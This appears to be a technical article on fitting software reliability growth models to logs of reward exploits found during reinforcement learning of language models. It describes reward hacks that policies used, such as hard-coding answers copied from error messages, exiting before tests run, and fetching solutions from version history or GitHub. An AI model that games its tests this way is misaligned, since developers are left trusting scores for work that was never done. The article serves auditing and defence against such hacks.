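# Software reliability growth models fitted to reward-exploit discovery curves

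## What does it mean to fit a reliability growth model to reward hacks?

Software reliability growth models are statistical models that forecast the discovery of faults in a program. They use the times at which testers found past faults to estimate how many faults remain and how much more testing it will take to find the next one. Engineers have used them since the early 1970s. Reinforcement learning, a method of training language models through rewards, produces a similar record, because the language model finds one way after another to collect reward without doing the task. Fitting a reliability growth model to this record is mathematically possible, but it is less clear whether the forecast would mean anything, because the language model acts as the tester and changes during training.

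### Reward hacks and exploits

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, or reward, and is updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model in training is the *policy*, and one attempt at a task is a *rollout*. The task, its tools and its scoring together make up the *environment*. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes the usual set-up for programming, in which the environment supplies a snapshot of a code repository and a description of a problem, and a hidden test suite, the *verifier*, determines the reward. In other settings the verifier may be a different kind of program or a second language model acting as judge. Automatic scoring means that people don't have to read every attempt, but passing the tests only approximates solving the problem.

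Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The verifier runs the function on three hidden lists, and after a failed submission the environment returns an error message with the list and the expected answer. In one rollout, the model submits a function that sorts the list and picks the middle value. In another, it collects the expected answers from the error messages and submits a function that hard-codes all three. Both functions earn full reward, but the second can't compute the median of any other list.

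The second rollout is a *reward hack*, meaning it earns reward without doing the intended task. Its method, copying answers out of error messages, is an *exploit*. If a thousand rollouts use the same method, the log contains a thousand reward hacks but only one exploit. Ending the program with a success code before the tests run would be a different exploit, which Gui lists among the known ones. If the team rewrites the error message so that it no longer shows the answers, that change is a *patch*. It closes the first exploit but not the early exit.

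Real cases can be about as crude. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked at code that had passed its tests and so entered the training data of an open coding agent. One submission skips the exact path that the test checks. Another detects the test's random seeds and returns answers from a table. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, report on a task to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format, where a program that printed "error" for every input got 75% of the best honest score. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with exactly that score, so they are very probably 53 reward hacks that use the same exploit. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a typical patch. After models had copied solutions from the repository's version history and from leftover build files, the developers deleted both from the environment.

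### Thirty exploits found, how many left?

A team that has audited an environment for several weeks and patched the 30 exploits it found would like to know how many remain and how soon the next will appear. It can probably continue training and watch for more exploits if two remain, but it needs to rebuild the verifier if 60 do.

Thirty is a plausible number. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers knew the total because they built the set themselves, whereas a team with a production environment does not know it.

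Zarov and colleagues come close to the imagined team. They trained a model across 147 environments and audited them throughout the run, with a new round every one to three days, each covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. They treated the environments as part of the system under test and merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Their first lesson was that the policy is "the most thorough auditor", since many classes of problem showed up in rollouts before anyone had spotted them in code review. This is recognisably software testing, with the policy as the tester, although the 305 fixes do not correspond to 305 exploits, because many of them dealt with crashes, broken tasks or wrong grading.

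### Reliability growth in software

Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, distinguishes failures from faults, though people often call both bugs. A *failure* occurs when the user perceives that the program has stopped delivering the expected service. A *fault* is the cause of a failure, and one fault can cause many failures. When testing produces a failure, engineers trace it to a fault and remove the fault. With fewer faults left, the time between failures tends to increase, and this increase is called reliability growth.

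In sample data from Lyu, a program fails 24 times in 70.7 hours of testing. The first twelve failures take 25.2 hours and the other twelve take 45.5, with a gap of 10.7 hours before the last. The slowdown is uneven (the thirteenth failure comes only 0.9 hours after the twelfth), so describing it requires a statistical model. A plot of the running total of faults against time climbs steeply and then bends towards the horizontal. Fitting a model means picking, from a family of such curves, the one that best matches the points so far. The level at which the fitted curve flattens is an estimate of the total number of faults, and subtracting the faults already found gives an estimate of those that remain.

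Reliability growth models came to software from hardware, where Northrop Aircraft had one in 1956, according to Lyu. Cusick (2019), in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering*, traces the first software version to Hudson in 1967 and the first published models to the early 1970s. One of these, from Jelinski and Moranda's *Software reliability Research* (1972), assumes a fixed but unknown number of faults, according to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015). Modellers measured time by the calendar until Musa (1975), in *A theory of software reliability and its application*, used execution time, the time a processor spends running the program, and applied the result to four medium-sized projects. A week in which nobody runs the software should not count as a week of testing, and Lyu credits the change with simpler models and better predictions. Goel and Okumoto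 (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, later modelled failures as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, a random stream of events whose average rate changes over time.

The simplest of these models make idealized assumptions. Sommerville (2008) points out in *Reliability growth models* that the 1972 equal-step model assumes that every repair is correct and every fault contributes equally to failures. In practice, programmers sometimes introduce a new fault while fixing an old one, and testers tend to find common faults early and rare ones late.

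### The correspondence

Carrying the models over to reinforcement learning means pairing off their parts:

| In software testing | In reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Fault: a defect in the program | Exploit: a distinct method of earning reward without doing the task |
| Failure: one occasion on which the program goes wrong | Reward hack: one rollout that uses an exploit |
| Tester | Policy |
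| Execution time | Rollouts |
| Repair | Patch |

The environment corresponds to the program under test. It is easy to mistake the policy for the program, because the policy is what developers are trying to improve. The *discovery curve* plots the running total of distinct exploits against search effort. Its *clock* is the measure of effort on the horizontal axis. Rollouts are the obvious choice, though training steps or tokens would also work.

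The team can now calculate an answer to its question. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its first ten exploits took 20,000 rollouts to appear, the next ten took 30,000 and the last ten took 58,000. Suppose also that every undiscovered exploit has the same chance of turning up in any given rollout, and that each patch permanently removes one exploit. These intervals are close to what one would expect, on average, from a *pool* of 36 exploits, where the pool is all the exploits that exist and could turn up. With 30 found, six remain. The next discovery should take six times as long as the first, roughly 10,000 rollouts compared with about 1,700, because there are now six exploits to find instead of 36.

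Several of the pairings in the table are less exact than they look. The number of exploits a team counts depends on how finely it sorts them. Gui sorts models' attempts to recover a hidden answer into three tiers, which contain fifteen patterns of commands, so a team could log the same behaviour as three exploits or as fifteen. Counting software faults poses a similar problem, but engineers can at least point to the line they repaired.

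Detection is a worse problem, because a crash is hard to miss, while a reward hack is recorded as a success and someone has to look for it. Zarov and colleagues searched for suspicious clusters of identical scores and rebuilt the work of the three best sessions in each environment to check what it did. Even careful searches miss some hacks, so *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats its own hacking rates as lower bounds. The times in a discovery log therefore show when people noticed each exploit, and the policy may have been using it for a long time by then.

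A patch also does not always work like a repair. Zarov and colleagues closed one exploit by scrubbing the solutions from an environment's version history, but an audit then found that 24 of 66 sessions had used another, fetching the code from GitHub instead.

### The tester does not stand still

A careful team could deal with most of that through better bookkeeping, but the pairing of tester and policy is a deeper problem. Growth models assume that the tester's skill stays constant, so a slowdown in discoveries reflects a shrinking supply of faults. This assumption is called *stationarity*, meaning that the way of searching, and with it each fault's chance of discovery, does not change over time. Lyu states this condition explicitly, allowing predictions from a fitted curve if the testing "doesn't radically change".

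Training is meant to change the model whose rollouts serve as the audit. In the run that supplied the audit rollouts for Zarov and colleagues, their model's average score on 16 benchmarks held out from training rose from 46.3% at the start of reinforcement learning to 51.8% at step 200. Human testers also learn on the job, but training updates the model after every batch of attempts so that it scores higher.

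Rajan had two of Anthropic's models attack the same 49 programming tasks, with the same tests and prompt, looking for wrong solutions that pass the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 tasks, or 22.4%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28 or 29 in each of three runs, an average of 57.8%. The result bears on training only by analogy, because it compares two separate models rather than two stages of one policy and counts vulnerable tasks rather than exploits. Still, it shows that a low count can reflect the attacker's limits, and Rajan concludes that a rate of this kind describes the tests and the attacker together.

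The same applies to the invented log of 30 exploits. A pool of 36 exploits would produce it, but so would a pool of 200 of which the policy, at its current skill, has a realistic chance of producing only 36. In the second case, the forecast of six remaining exploits would be right for the current policy but far too low for the environment, and further training could expose the error at any point.

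### No direct study so far

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a reliability growth model to reward exploits. Searches that month for the models by name and for related methods, such as the capture–recapture method ecologists use to estimate how many animals a survey has missed, found none. Some developer may have tried it privately.

A growth model fitted to reward hacks would have to estimate how many exploits nobody has seen yet, whereas the closest published work forecasts other things. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before training begins, when detectable reward hacking will start. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) takes 14 families of answers that might fool a language model acting as judge, measures how often each judge wrongly accepts them, and uses this and other measurements to predict which ones a policy will exploit. EleutherAI's *reward hacking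 indicators* forecasts how often a policy uses a given exploit, with a sampling method that detects exploits while they are still rare but underestimates their absolute rates by orders of magnitude early in training. The available evidence for estimating the number of unseen exploits comes from software, where the tester was usually a person or a fixed test procedure, and from studies of reward hacking that had other aims.

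## How do the Jelinski–Moranda, Goel–Okumoto and Musa models produce a forecast?

Chan (1986), in *Software reliability prediction*, divides a forecast into three parts: a model of how the gaps between discoveries arise, a method for estimating the model's unknown quantities from the log, and a method for calculating probabilities for the next gap from those estimates. A mistake in any part can ruin the forecast. The classical models differ mainly in the first part. Most start from a pool of undiscovered faults, each with some chance of being found in the next stretch of testing.

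### Jelinski–Moranda: a pool of equal faults

According to Farr's *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation* (1983), Jelinski and Moranda developed their model at McDonnell Douglas for a Navy system and several modules of the Apollo software. The model's two unknowns are N, the number of faults at the start, and φ (phi), the rate at which testing finds each fault. For reward exploits, N is the size of the pool and φ is the *per-exploit discovery rate*, the chance per rollout of finding a given undiscovered exploit.

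The invented log of 30 exploits fits a pool of 36 and a φ of about 1 in 62,600. At the start there are 36 exploits to find, so the chance that a rollout reveals a new one is about 36 in 62,600, or 1 in 1,740. Once the team has patched the first exploit, the chance drops to 35 in 62,600. Before the i-th discovery, i − 1 exploits have gone and N − i + 1 remain, so the overall discovery rate is

λᵢ = φ(N − i + 1)

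On a graph, this rate looks like a staircase, staying level between discoveries and dropping by φ at each one.

The next step is to describe how long each wait lasts. If every rollout has the same small chance of revealing something new, the number of rollouts until that happens follows, to a close approximation, an exponential distribution with an average of 1/λᵢ. Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, justifies the same approximation for programs that process independent, randomly chosen inputs. Writing tᵢ for the length of the i-th gap, its probability density is

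f(tᵢ) = λᵢ e^(−λᵢtᵢ)

This formula measures how well a gap of a given length agrees with given values of N and φ. Because the model treats the gaps as independent, multiplying their densities gives the same measure for the whole log, which statisticians call the likelihood. For n discoveries,

L(N, φ) = λ₁e^(−λ₁t₁) × λ₂e^(−λ₂t₂) × … × λₙe^(−λₙtₙ)

The maximum likelihood method chooses the N and φ that make L as large as possible. It is easier to work with the logarithm of L, which peaks at the same place:

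ln L = Σ ln(N − i + 1) + n ln φ − φ Σ (N − i + 1)tᵢ

Each sum runs over the discoveries, from i = 1 to n. At the peak, a small change in φ or N makes no difference to ln L. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives the pair of estimating equations that Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models*, uses, where T is the total of all the gaps:

φ = n / Σ (N − i + 1)tᵢ

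Σ 1/(N − i + 1) = φT

The equation for φ divides the number of discoveries by the total exposure, much as epidemiologists divide cases of a disease by person-years. If 36 exploits are undiscovered for 1,740 rollouts, that stretch contributes about 62,600 exploit-rollouts of exposure. If every gap in the invented log had exactly the length the model expects for a pool of 36, the total exposure would be 1.88 million exploit-rollouts, and φ would be 30 discoveries divided by 1.88 million, or about 1 in 62,600.

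Dividing both sides of the equation for N by φ puts the sum of the expected gap lengths on the left and the observed length of the log on the right. Before the division, both sides are about 1.72 for the invented log. The left side is 1/36 + 1/35 + … + 1/7, and the right side is φT, or 108,000 divided by 62,600. The equation has no closed-form solution, so a computer has to search for N, and a finite solution exists only if the gaps tend to lengthen.

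With the estimates in hand, the forecast takes one line of arithmetic. There are N − n exploits left, and the average wait for the next is

1 / (φ(N − n))

The median wait is 0.69 times the average, because an exponential distribution has many short waits and a few very long ones. With six exploits left in the invented log, the average wait is about 10,400 rollouts and the median about 7,200.

Farr also gives the expected time to find the next several faults, which is the sum of the expected waits for each. Finding all six remaining exploits would take about 153,000 rollouts on average, compared with 108,000 for the first 30. The last one would account for 62,600 of the 153,000.

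### Goel–Okumoto: a Poisson process

Goel and Okumoto replaced the staircase with a smooth curve. In their model, m(t) is the expected number of discoveries by the time the clock reads t, a is the expected number in the long run, and b is the discovery rate of each fault, the same quantity as φ. New discoveries arrive at a rate proportional to the expected number of undiscovered faults:

m′(t) = b(a − m(t))

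Here m′(t) is the slope of the curve. Starting from zero discoveries, the solution is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

The curve flattens towards a. Subtracting the curve's value at time t from a gives the expected number of discoveries remaining, a·e^(−bt), and multiplying that number by b gives the current discovery rate. The number of discoveries in any interval follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that occur independently of one another. Its mean is the curve's rise over the interval.

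Abdel-Ghaly points out that the proportionality argument explains the shape of the curve but gives no reason for the counts to be Poisson. A better derivation starts from Jelinski–Moranda. Suppose N is itself random, with a Poisson distribution of average a, as though the programmers' mistakes were independent accidents. By time t, testing has found each fault with probability 1 − e^(−bt), independently of the others. Randomly dividing a Poisson count in this way gives two independent Poisson counts. The faults found average a(1 − e^(−bt)) and those remaining average a·e^(−bt). The same argument works if we divide the faults among successive intervals of testing, so the discoveries form exactly the process Goel and Okumoto proposed.

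*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (Pai, 2002) calls the Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto models mathematically equivalent because their average curves are the same, but their forecasts differ when testers find more or fewer faults than expected. Suppose that the pool size and the rate are known and that testers have found 33 faults when the curve predicted 30. Under Jelinski–Moranda with N = 36, three faults remain instead of six. Under Goel–Okumoto with a = 36, the expected remainder is still six, because the number left is independent of the number found. In a real fit, the extra finds would still affect the forecast by changing the estimates of a and b.

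A random N also means that the pool might already be empty. Goel–Okumoto gives this a probability of e^(−R), where R is the expected remainder. Because the next discovery may never come, its average waiting time does not exist, and the forecast has to be a probability over a chosen period instead. The chance of at least one discovery in the next s units of the clock is

1 − exp(−R(1 − e^(−bs)))

For the invented log, this gives a 61% chance of a new exploit in the next 10,000 rollouts. Jelinski–Moranda gives 62%.

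### Musa: the rate falls with the count, measured in processor time

Musa's basic execution-time model is built around the overall failure rate, which engineers can measure directly. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define λ₀ as the failure rate when observation begins and ν₀ (nu) as the total number of failures that would occur in unlimited testing. If all faults are equally likely to cause failures, each correction lowers the rate by the same amount. The rate λ therefore falls in a straight line with the expected number of failures so far, μ (mu):

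λ = λ₀(1 − μ/ν₀)

Since λ is also the speed at which μ grows, this leads to the curve

μ(τ) = ν₀(1 − e^(−λ₀τ/ν₀))

where τ (tau) is execution time. It is the Goel–Okumoto curve with a = ν₀ and b = λ₀/ν₀.

Musa and Ackerman show the output for a system that had failed 98 times in 11.03 hours of processor time. The program estimated 105 failures in total, with 95% confidence limits of 101 and 115, and an initial rate of 12.97 failures per hour. With seven of the 105 failures still to come, the straight-line rule gives a current rate of one fifteenth of the initial rate, or 0.86 per hour. The printed estimate is 0.85, and the difference is due to rounding.

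Musa abandoned calendar time because the stress that makes software fail is closely related to processor time, as he explained in the workshop paper *Software Reliability Modeling*. Suppose testers run a program for two hours on Monday and find one fault, then run it for 20 hours on Tuesday and find five. The software appears to be getting worse if faults are counted per day, but the rate per hour of execution has fallen from one fault every two hours to one every four. For reward exploits, measuring time in rollouts similarly corrects for a training cluster being busier on some days than on others.

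Managers still need dates, so Musa added a separate calculation that uses the available staff and computer time to convert execution time into calendar time.

However, processor time has a limit as a clock. Musa and Ackerman say that it accurately reflects the stress on a program when testers choose inputs at random from an *operational profile*, a list of the possible inputs and how often each occurs. Processor time can be adjusted for some differences from normal use. In Musa and Ackerman's example, the testers avoided repeating similar cases, so an hour of testing counted as two hours of operation. This adjustment works because the ratio stays fixed. Counting rollouts similarly corrects for how much a policy has searched, but not for changes in how well it searches.

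### When some faults are easier to find than others

All the models so far give every fault the same rate, which Abdel-Ghaly considers extremely implausible. Testers tend to find faults with high rates first, so discoveries slow down both because fewer faults remain and because those that remain are harder to find. An equal-rate model attributes the slowdown only to there being fewer faults. If an environment still has many exploits that are each hard to find, such a model will tend to underestimate how many remain.

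There is direct evidence that faults differ in size. In experiments by Nagel that Miller describes, programmers wrote two versions of a program from each specification, and testers debugged each version from the beginning 50 times. The repetition made it possible to estimate the rates of individual faults, which roughly followed a geometric sequence, with each rate a constant fraction of the one before. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (Wagner and Fischer, 2006) reports the same pattern in older telecommunications projects at Siemens, with a fraction between 0.92 and 0.96. At those values, the 30th-largest fault has between 9% and 31% of the rate of the largest.

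The Musa–Okumoto model allows for this pattern in a simple way. Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, replaced the straight line with an exponential decline:

λ = λ₀e^(−θμ)

Here θ (theta) is the approximate fraction by which each discovery lowers the overall rate. If θ is 0.05, each discovery removes about 5% of the remaining rate, so early discoveries lower the rate by more than late ones. The same rule holds if the faults' rates form a geometric sequence and testers find the faults strictly from the highest rate to the lowest. If each fault has 95% of the rate of the one before, removing the first leaves 95% of the old total. Real discoveries don't come in exactly this order, so the match is only approximate.

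To obtain the discovery curve, note again that λ is the slope of μ. Rearranging the equation gives e^(θμ)dμ = λ₀dτ, and adding up both sides from the start of testing gives (e^(θμ) − 1)/θ = λ₀τ. Solving for μ produces

μ(τ) = (1/θ) ln(λ₀θτ + 1)

A logarithm grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit, so this curve never levels off. The current rate is λ₀/(λ₀θτ + 1), which approaches zero without reaching it. Musa and Ackerman recommend the model for programs with a very uneven operational profile, where a few inputs are far more common than the rest.

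Littlewood's model keeps a finite pool but gives each fault its own rate. The rates come from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive numbers, with parameters α (alpha) and β (beta). Before testing begins, the average rate is α/β. A fault that has survived testing up to time t is more likely to be a small one, and Abdel-Ghaly uses Bayes' theorem to show that its average rate is now

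α/(β + t)

After n discoveries, the overall rate is (N − n)α/(β + t). It drops when testers find a fault, as in Jelinski–Moranda, but it also declines while they find nothing. In Jelinski–Moranda, a quiet week leaves the rate of the remaining faults where it was, whereas in Littlewood's model it is evidence that those faults are hard to trigger. The expected number of discoveries by time t is

N(1 − (β/(β + t))^α)

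The Littlewood–Verrall model does without a pool. It describes the gaps directly, and allows for repairs whose effect is uncertain. During the i-th gap, the program has a failure rate drawn at random from a gamma distribution with parameters α and ψ(i), where ψ (psi) is a function that the modeller chooses. Abdel-Ghaly uses a straight line, ψ(i) = β₁ + β₂i. If β₂ is positive, the rates tend to fall from one gap to the next, but any single rate may be higher than the one before it. In this way, the model allows for a repair that makes matters worse, such as a patch that closes one exploit and opens another. If α is greater than 1, the average length of the i-th gap is

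ψ(i)/(α − 1)

Putting i = n + 1 into this formula gives the forecast for the next discovery. The model has no N, so it can estimate when the next exploit will appear but not how many are left.

### Finite and infinite pools

Miller showed that most of these models belong to one family. Give the i-th fault its own rate, φᵢ, and suppose that its first appearance follows an exponential distribution. By time t, testers will have found it with probability 1 − e^(−φᵢt), so the expected number of discoveries is the sum of these probabilities:

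M(t) = Σ (1 − e^(−φᵢt))

Choosing a model then means choosing a collection of fault rates. Jelinski–Moranda uses a fixed number of equal rates, and Goel–Okumoto uses a Poisson-distributed number of equal rates. Littlewood's model uses gamma-distributed rates, and the Musa–Okumoto curve is a limiting case of the gamma family. Littlewood–Verrall differs because it assigns rates to the gaps between failures instead of to faults.

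The sum may have infinitely many terms, provided that the rates shrink fast enough for their total to be finite. An infinite total would mean infinitely many failures as soon as testing began. Miller suggests that infinitely many faults in a program of finite length may describe reality, or may be a convenient approximation to a large but finite number. Wagner and Fischer defend an infinite pool by arguing that repairs and updates keep adding faults, although their software still needs an upper limit to calculate anything.

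The forecast depends heavily on the choice of model. The table applies three models to the invented log. Goel–Okumoto has a = 36 and b = 1/62,600. Littlewood has a pool of 55, α = 1 and β = 90,000 rollouts. Musa–Okumoto starts at 0.65 discoveries per 1,000 rollouts and has θ = 0.0505. These values put each curve close to the log, but they are not maximum likelihood estimates.

| Rollouts | Exploits in the invented log | Goel–Okumoto | Littlewood | Musa–Okumoto |
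|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 50,000 | 20 | 19.8 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| 108,000 | 30 | 29.6 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 216,000 | not yet known | 34.9 | 38.8 | 41.4 |
| 1,000,000 | not yet known | 36.0 | 50.5 | 69.8 |

All three curves are within one exploit of the logged count wherever there is data. They also roughly agree over the next 10,000 rollouts, forecasting 0.9, 1.2 and 1.4 new exploits, but after a million rollouts the highest forecast is nearly twice the lowest. The estimated number of exploits remaining now is about six under Goel–Okumoto, 25 under Littlewood and unlimited under Musa–Okumoto.

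A team that uses an infinite model therefore can't estimate how many exploits are left, but it can forecast how many will appear in the next 50,000 rollouts or how long the discovery rate will take to fall below a target. Abdel-Ghaly prefers forecasts of this kind even for finite pools, because the number of remaining faults is a poor guide to reliability. A program with twenty faults that each cause a failure once a century is more reliable than a program with one fault that causes a failure every day.

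### What the models assume

Six assumptions lie behind the simplest models. The variants relax some of them.

1. The pool is fixed. Every exploit exists when the log begins, and nothing adds to the supply. Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022), in *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, note that modern developers often add code throughout the test period. Farr describes an extension by Jelinski and Moranda for unfinished programs, which multiplies the discovery rate by the fraction of the program written so far. A team that keeps adding tasks to its environment could make a similar correction if it knew how large the finished set would be.

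2. Every exploit has the same discovery rate. Jelinski–Moranda, Goel–Okumoto and Musa's basic model all need this assumption. Littlewood's model replaces it with a gamma distribution of rates, which is weaker but still an assumption about exploits that nobody has seen.

3. Discoveries are independent. Finding one exploit makes no other exploit easier or harder to find. Miller reports that Migneault, in experiments at NASA, saw a program with two bugs fail more often than the separate failure rates of the bugs would suggest. Exploits could interact too. A policy that has learned to read the test files, for example, may be more likely to discover that it can overwrite them.

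4. Repairs are perfect and immediate. The requirement of immediacy is easy to relax, because Farr suggests simply not counting repeat failures from a fault that testers have already found. For imperfect repairs, Musa introduced a fault reduction factor, the net number of faults removed per failure. If 100 failures lead to repairs that remove 100 faults but introduce five new ones, the factor is 0.95. Mičko and colleagues add that testers are less likely to catch faults introduced by repairs, because they retest the code less thoroughly than they tested it the first time.

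5. Someone notices every discovery when it happens. If reviewers catch each reward hack with a fixed probability of one in ten, the log still covers the whole pool, but each exploit enters it at a tenth of its true rate. An exploit that reviewers can't recognise never enters the log, and the estimate of N leaves it out.

6. The way of testing does not change. This is the assumption of stationarity, and it is what allows φ to be a constant. Musa and Ackerman express it as an unchanged operational profile. Miller warns that exponential waiting times can fail when a program's inputs change over time in a non-random way or have a "memory". A policy in training has a memory by design, since each update depends on the rewards from earlier rollouts. An update may make one exploit more likely and another less likely, in which case φ has no single value to estimate, even if the pool itself stays the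 same.

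## How would one fit the models to a log of reward hacks?

Fitting starts with a list of rollouts that someone has flagged as reward hacks. One then reduces this list to a much shorter record of either the time of each discovery or, in the version of Goel–Okumoto that Pai describes, the number of discoveries in each test interval and the time the interval ended.

Suppose a team divides an audit into four equal blocks of rollouts and counts 16 new exploits in the first block, then 8, 4 and 2. These counts and the variations below are invented. The team had to make several decisions to get these counts, and different decisions would have given a different curve from the same rollouts.

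### When two hacks count as one exploit

Bug reports raise the same problem. Ideally, analysts would trace each report to the fault behind it, but Mičko and colleagues note that this takes a great deal of time, so they filter out duplicates and count each remaining report as one fault. This shortcut is riskier with reward hacks, because nobody marks repeated uses of an exploit as duplicates.

A workable rule is that two hacks use the same exploit if one patch would close both. Suppose ending the program early earns full reward in 40 tasks. The team has found one exploit if the tasks share a test runner, but 40 if each task has its own runner and needs its own repair. The rule still requires some judgement, because a broad patch, such as cutting off network access, can close several narrow exploits.

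How finely the team sorts its exploits affects the curve's shape as well as its height. Suppose the pool of 36 equally likely exploits from the earlier invented log is really six methods with six variants each. After 20,000 rollouts, the policy will have found about ten of the 36 variants but five of the six methods, since any variant reveals its method. After 108,000 rollouts, it will have found about 30 variants and almost certainly all six methods. A team that counts methods will then see a flat curve and correctly conclude that there are no more to find, while a team that counts variants will correctly expect six more.

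Changing the sorting rule halfway is worse, because reviewers who sort more finely as they gain experience will add discoveries to the end of the log, which straightens the discovery curve and inflates the estimated pool of hacks. The team should re-sort the whole log under one rule before fitting any model.

### Choosing the clock

If every training step uses the same number of rollouts, measuring time in steps or in rollouts gives the same curve with different labels on the axis. But if the team doubles the rollouts per step halfway through, a curve plotted against steps will show a burst of discoveries that only reflects the extra searching.

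Measuring in tokens can give yet another answer. Suppose the average rollout doubles in length from each block to the next. The four blocks then have lengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in tokens, and the discovery rate falls by a factor of 64 between the first block and the last, instead of 8. Goel–Okumoto estimates the pool at 30 when fitted to the token version, with practically nothing left to find, compared with 32 when fitted to the rollout version.

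The better clock is the one on which each unit gives an undiscovered exploit the same chance of being found. If exploits mostly appear in the final submission, long and short rollouts each offer one chance, so rollouts are the better unit. If the policy comes across exploits while exploring the files, a long rollout offers more chances, so tokens are the better unit. The team can check which case applies by testing whether long rollouts reveal more new exploits than short ones from the same block.

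The mix of tasks also affects the curve's shape. Mičko and colleagues note that adding new functionality during testing can make the curve less concave, and re-running old tests can make it more concave. By analogy, adding new tasks would straighten a curve of exploits, and repeatedly sampling the same few tasks would make it level off.

### First occurrence or detection

Each exploit has at least two dates: the rollout in which the policy first used it and the day someone noticed it. Suppose the counts of 16, 8, 4 and 2 are by first use, and reviewers always notice an exploit one block later. At the end of the fourth block they know of only 28 exploits, and the counts by detection date are 0, 16, 8 and 4. This curve starts slowly, and fitting the Goel–Okumoto model to it gives no finite estimate, for reasons given below.

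If the reviewers search the saved rollouts and date each exploit by its first use, the log shows 16, 8, 4 and 0 exploits in the four blocks. The two exploits from the last block are missing because nobody has noticed them yet. This makes the curve look flatter than it should, and the estimated pool is about 29 instead of the correct 32.

The remedy is to date each hack by its first use and end the window early enough for detection to catch up. Dropping the fourth block leaves 16, 8, 4, and a fit to those three numbers gives 32 again. The team needs to keep its old rollouts and have some idea of how long detection takes. Real delays vary, so a few late detections would remain.

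Another option is to model the slow start. Mičko and colleagues list an S-shaped version of Goel–Okumoto:

m(t) = a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt))

This curve results if the time until an exploit first occurs and the time from then until someone notices it are both exponential with rate b. There is no particular reason for the two times to have the same average, though, and a team that can recover the dates of first use doesn't need to assume they do.

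### Patched or left open

A team will probably collect exploits for a while and patch them in a batch, whereas Goel–Okumoto assumes that each one is repaired immediately. Dewanji's model, in *Software Reliability Modeling based on Non-homogeneous Poisson Process for Error Occurrence*, instead assumes that programmers correct errors at fixed debugging times. The model by Gokhale, Philip and colleagues, in *A Non-Homogeneous Markov Software Reliability Model with Imperfect Repair*, allows for repairs that take time and may go wrong.

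Late patching need not change the discovery curve if the team counts only the first use of each exploit, as Farr suggests for software failures. If exploits are left open, the team can also count repeat uses to see directly whether some exploits are much more common than others.

However, an open exploit can make others harder to find. A program that exits before the tests run already gets the reward, so the same rollout is unlikely to also overwrite the test files. Suppose half the rollouts in the third and fourth blocks used an exploit the team had already logged, and none of those rollouts could reveal a new one. Those two blocks then contained half as much searching as the clock shows. Correcting the clock raises the Goel–Okumoto estimate of remaining exploits from two to about seven. An open exploit also keeps earning reward during training, which changes the policy's search in ways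 that adjusting the clock can't correct.

### Fitting two models to 16, 8, 4 and 2

In the Goel–Okumoto model, an undiscovered exploit has probability e^(−b) of remaining undiscovered through the next block. Each count in the log is half the one before, so e^(−b) = 1/2 and b = ln 2, or about 0.69 per block. The first block should therefore reveal half of the total pool, a. It revealed 16 exploits, so a = 32. The fitted curve passes through every point, and an estimated two exploits remain undiscovered.

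The Musa–Okumoto curve, which has no upper limit, needs a numerical search. For block counts, the log-likelihood is

Σ (nᵢ ln mᵢ − mᵢ)

plus a constant that is the same for both models, where nᵢ is the number of discoveries in block i and mᵢ is the number that the model expects. The maximum is at λ₀θ ≈ 3.1, with θ ≈ 0.087 and an initial rate of about 36 exploits per block.

| Blocks | Invented count | Goel–Okumoto | Musa–Okumoto |
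|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16.0 | 16.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 to 8 | not yet known | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| 5 to 16 | not yet known | 2.0 | 15.4 |

Goel–Okumoto fits the counts perfectly, but the log favors it only slightly over Musa–Okumoto. Its log-likelihood is 0.37 higher, so the log is about 1.4 times as probable under Goel–Okumoto. Both models have two adjustable parameters, so the usual penalties for complexity don't favor either one. The perfect fit is also partly luck, because a block with a true average of 8 could easily have a count of 6 or 11. The forecasts differ much more. Over the next twelve blocks, Goel–Okumoto predicts two more exploits and Musa–Okumoto about fifteen.

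With so little data, holding some back hardly helps the team choose between the models. From the first three blocks, Goel–Okumoto forecasts 2 exploits in the fourth and Musa–Okumoto forecasts 3.5, and the actual count of 2 is unsurprising under either. The team can tell the models apart only by continuing the audit. Over four more blocks of the same kind of search, the forecasts differ by nearly six exploits. If the team takes both fits at face value, the probability of finding five or more new exploits in those blocks is 4% under Goel–Okumoto and 87% under Musa–Okumoto.

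A close fit is a poor guide to forecast accuracy in software too. Mičko and colleagues cite a comparison by Rahmani and co-workers of three models on five open-source projects, in which the Weibull model fitted best and predicted worst. With a log this short, it makes sense to report both forecasts. If the decision to keep training depends on which forecast is right, the team doesn't yet have enough data to decide.

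### When no finite estimate exists

Some logs give no estimate of the pool. For Goel–Okumoto, the reason is easiest to see by taking the number of discoveries as given and looking only at their times. Over a window of length T, the model treats these as independent draws from a distribution that declines as e^(−bt). Its mean is

1/b − T/(e^(bT) − 1)

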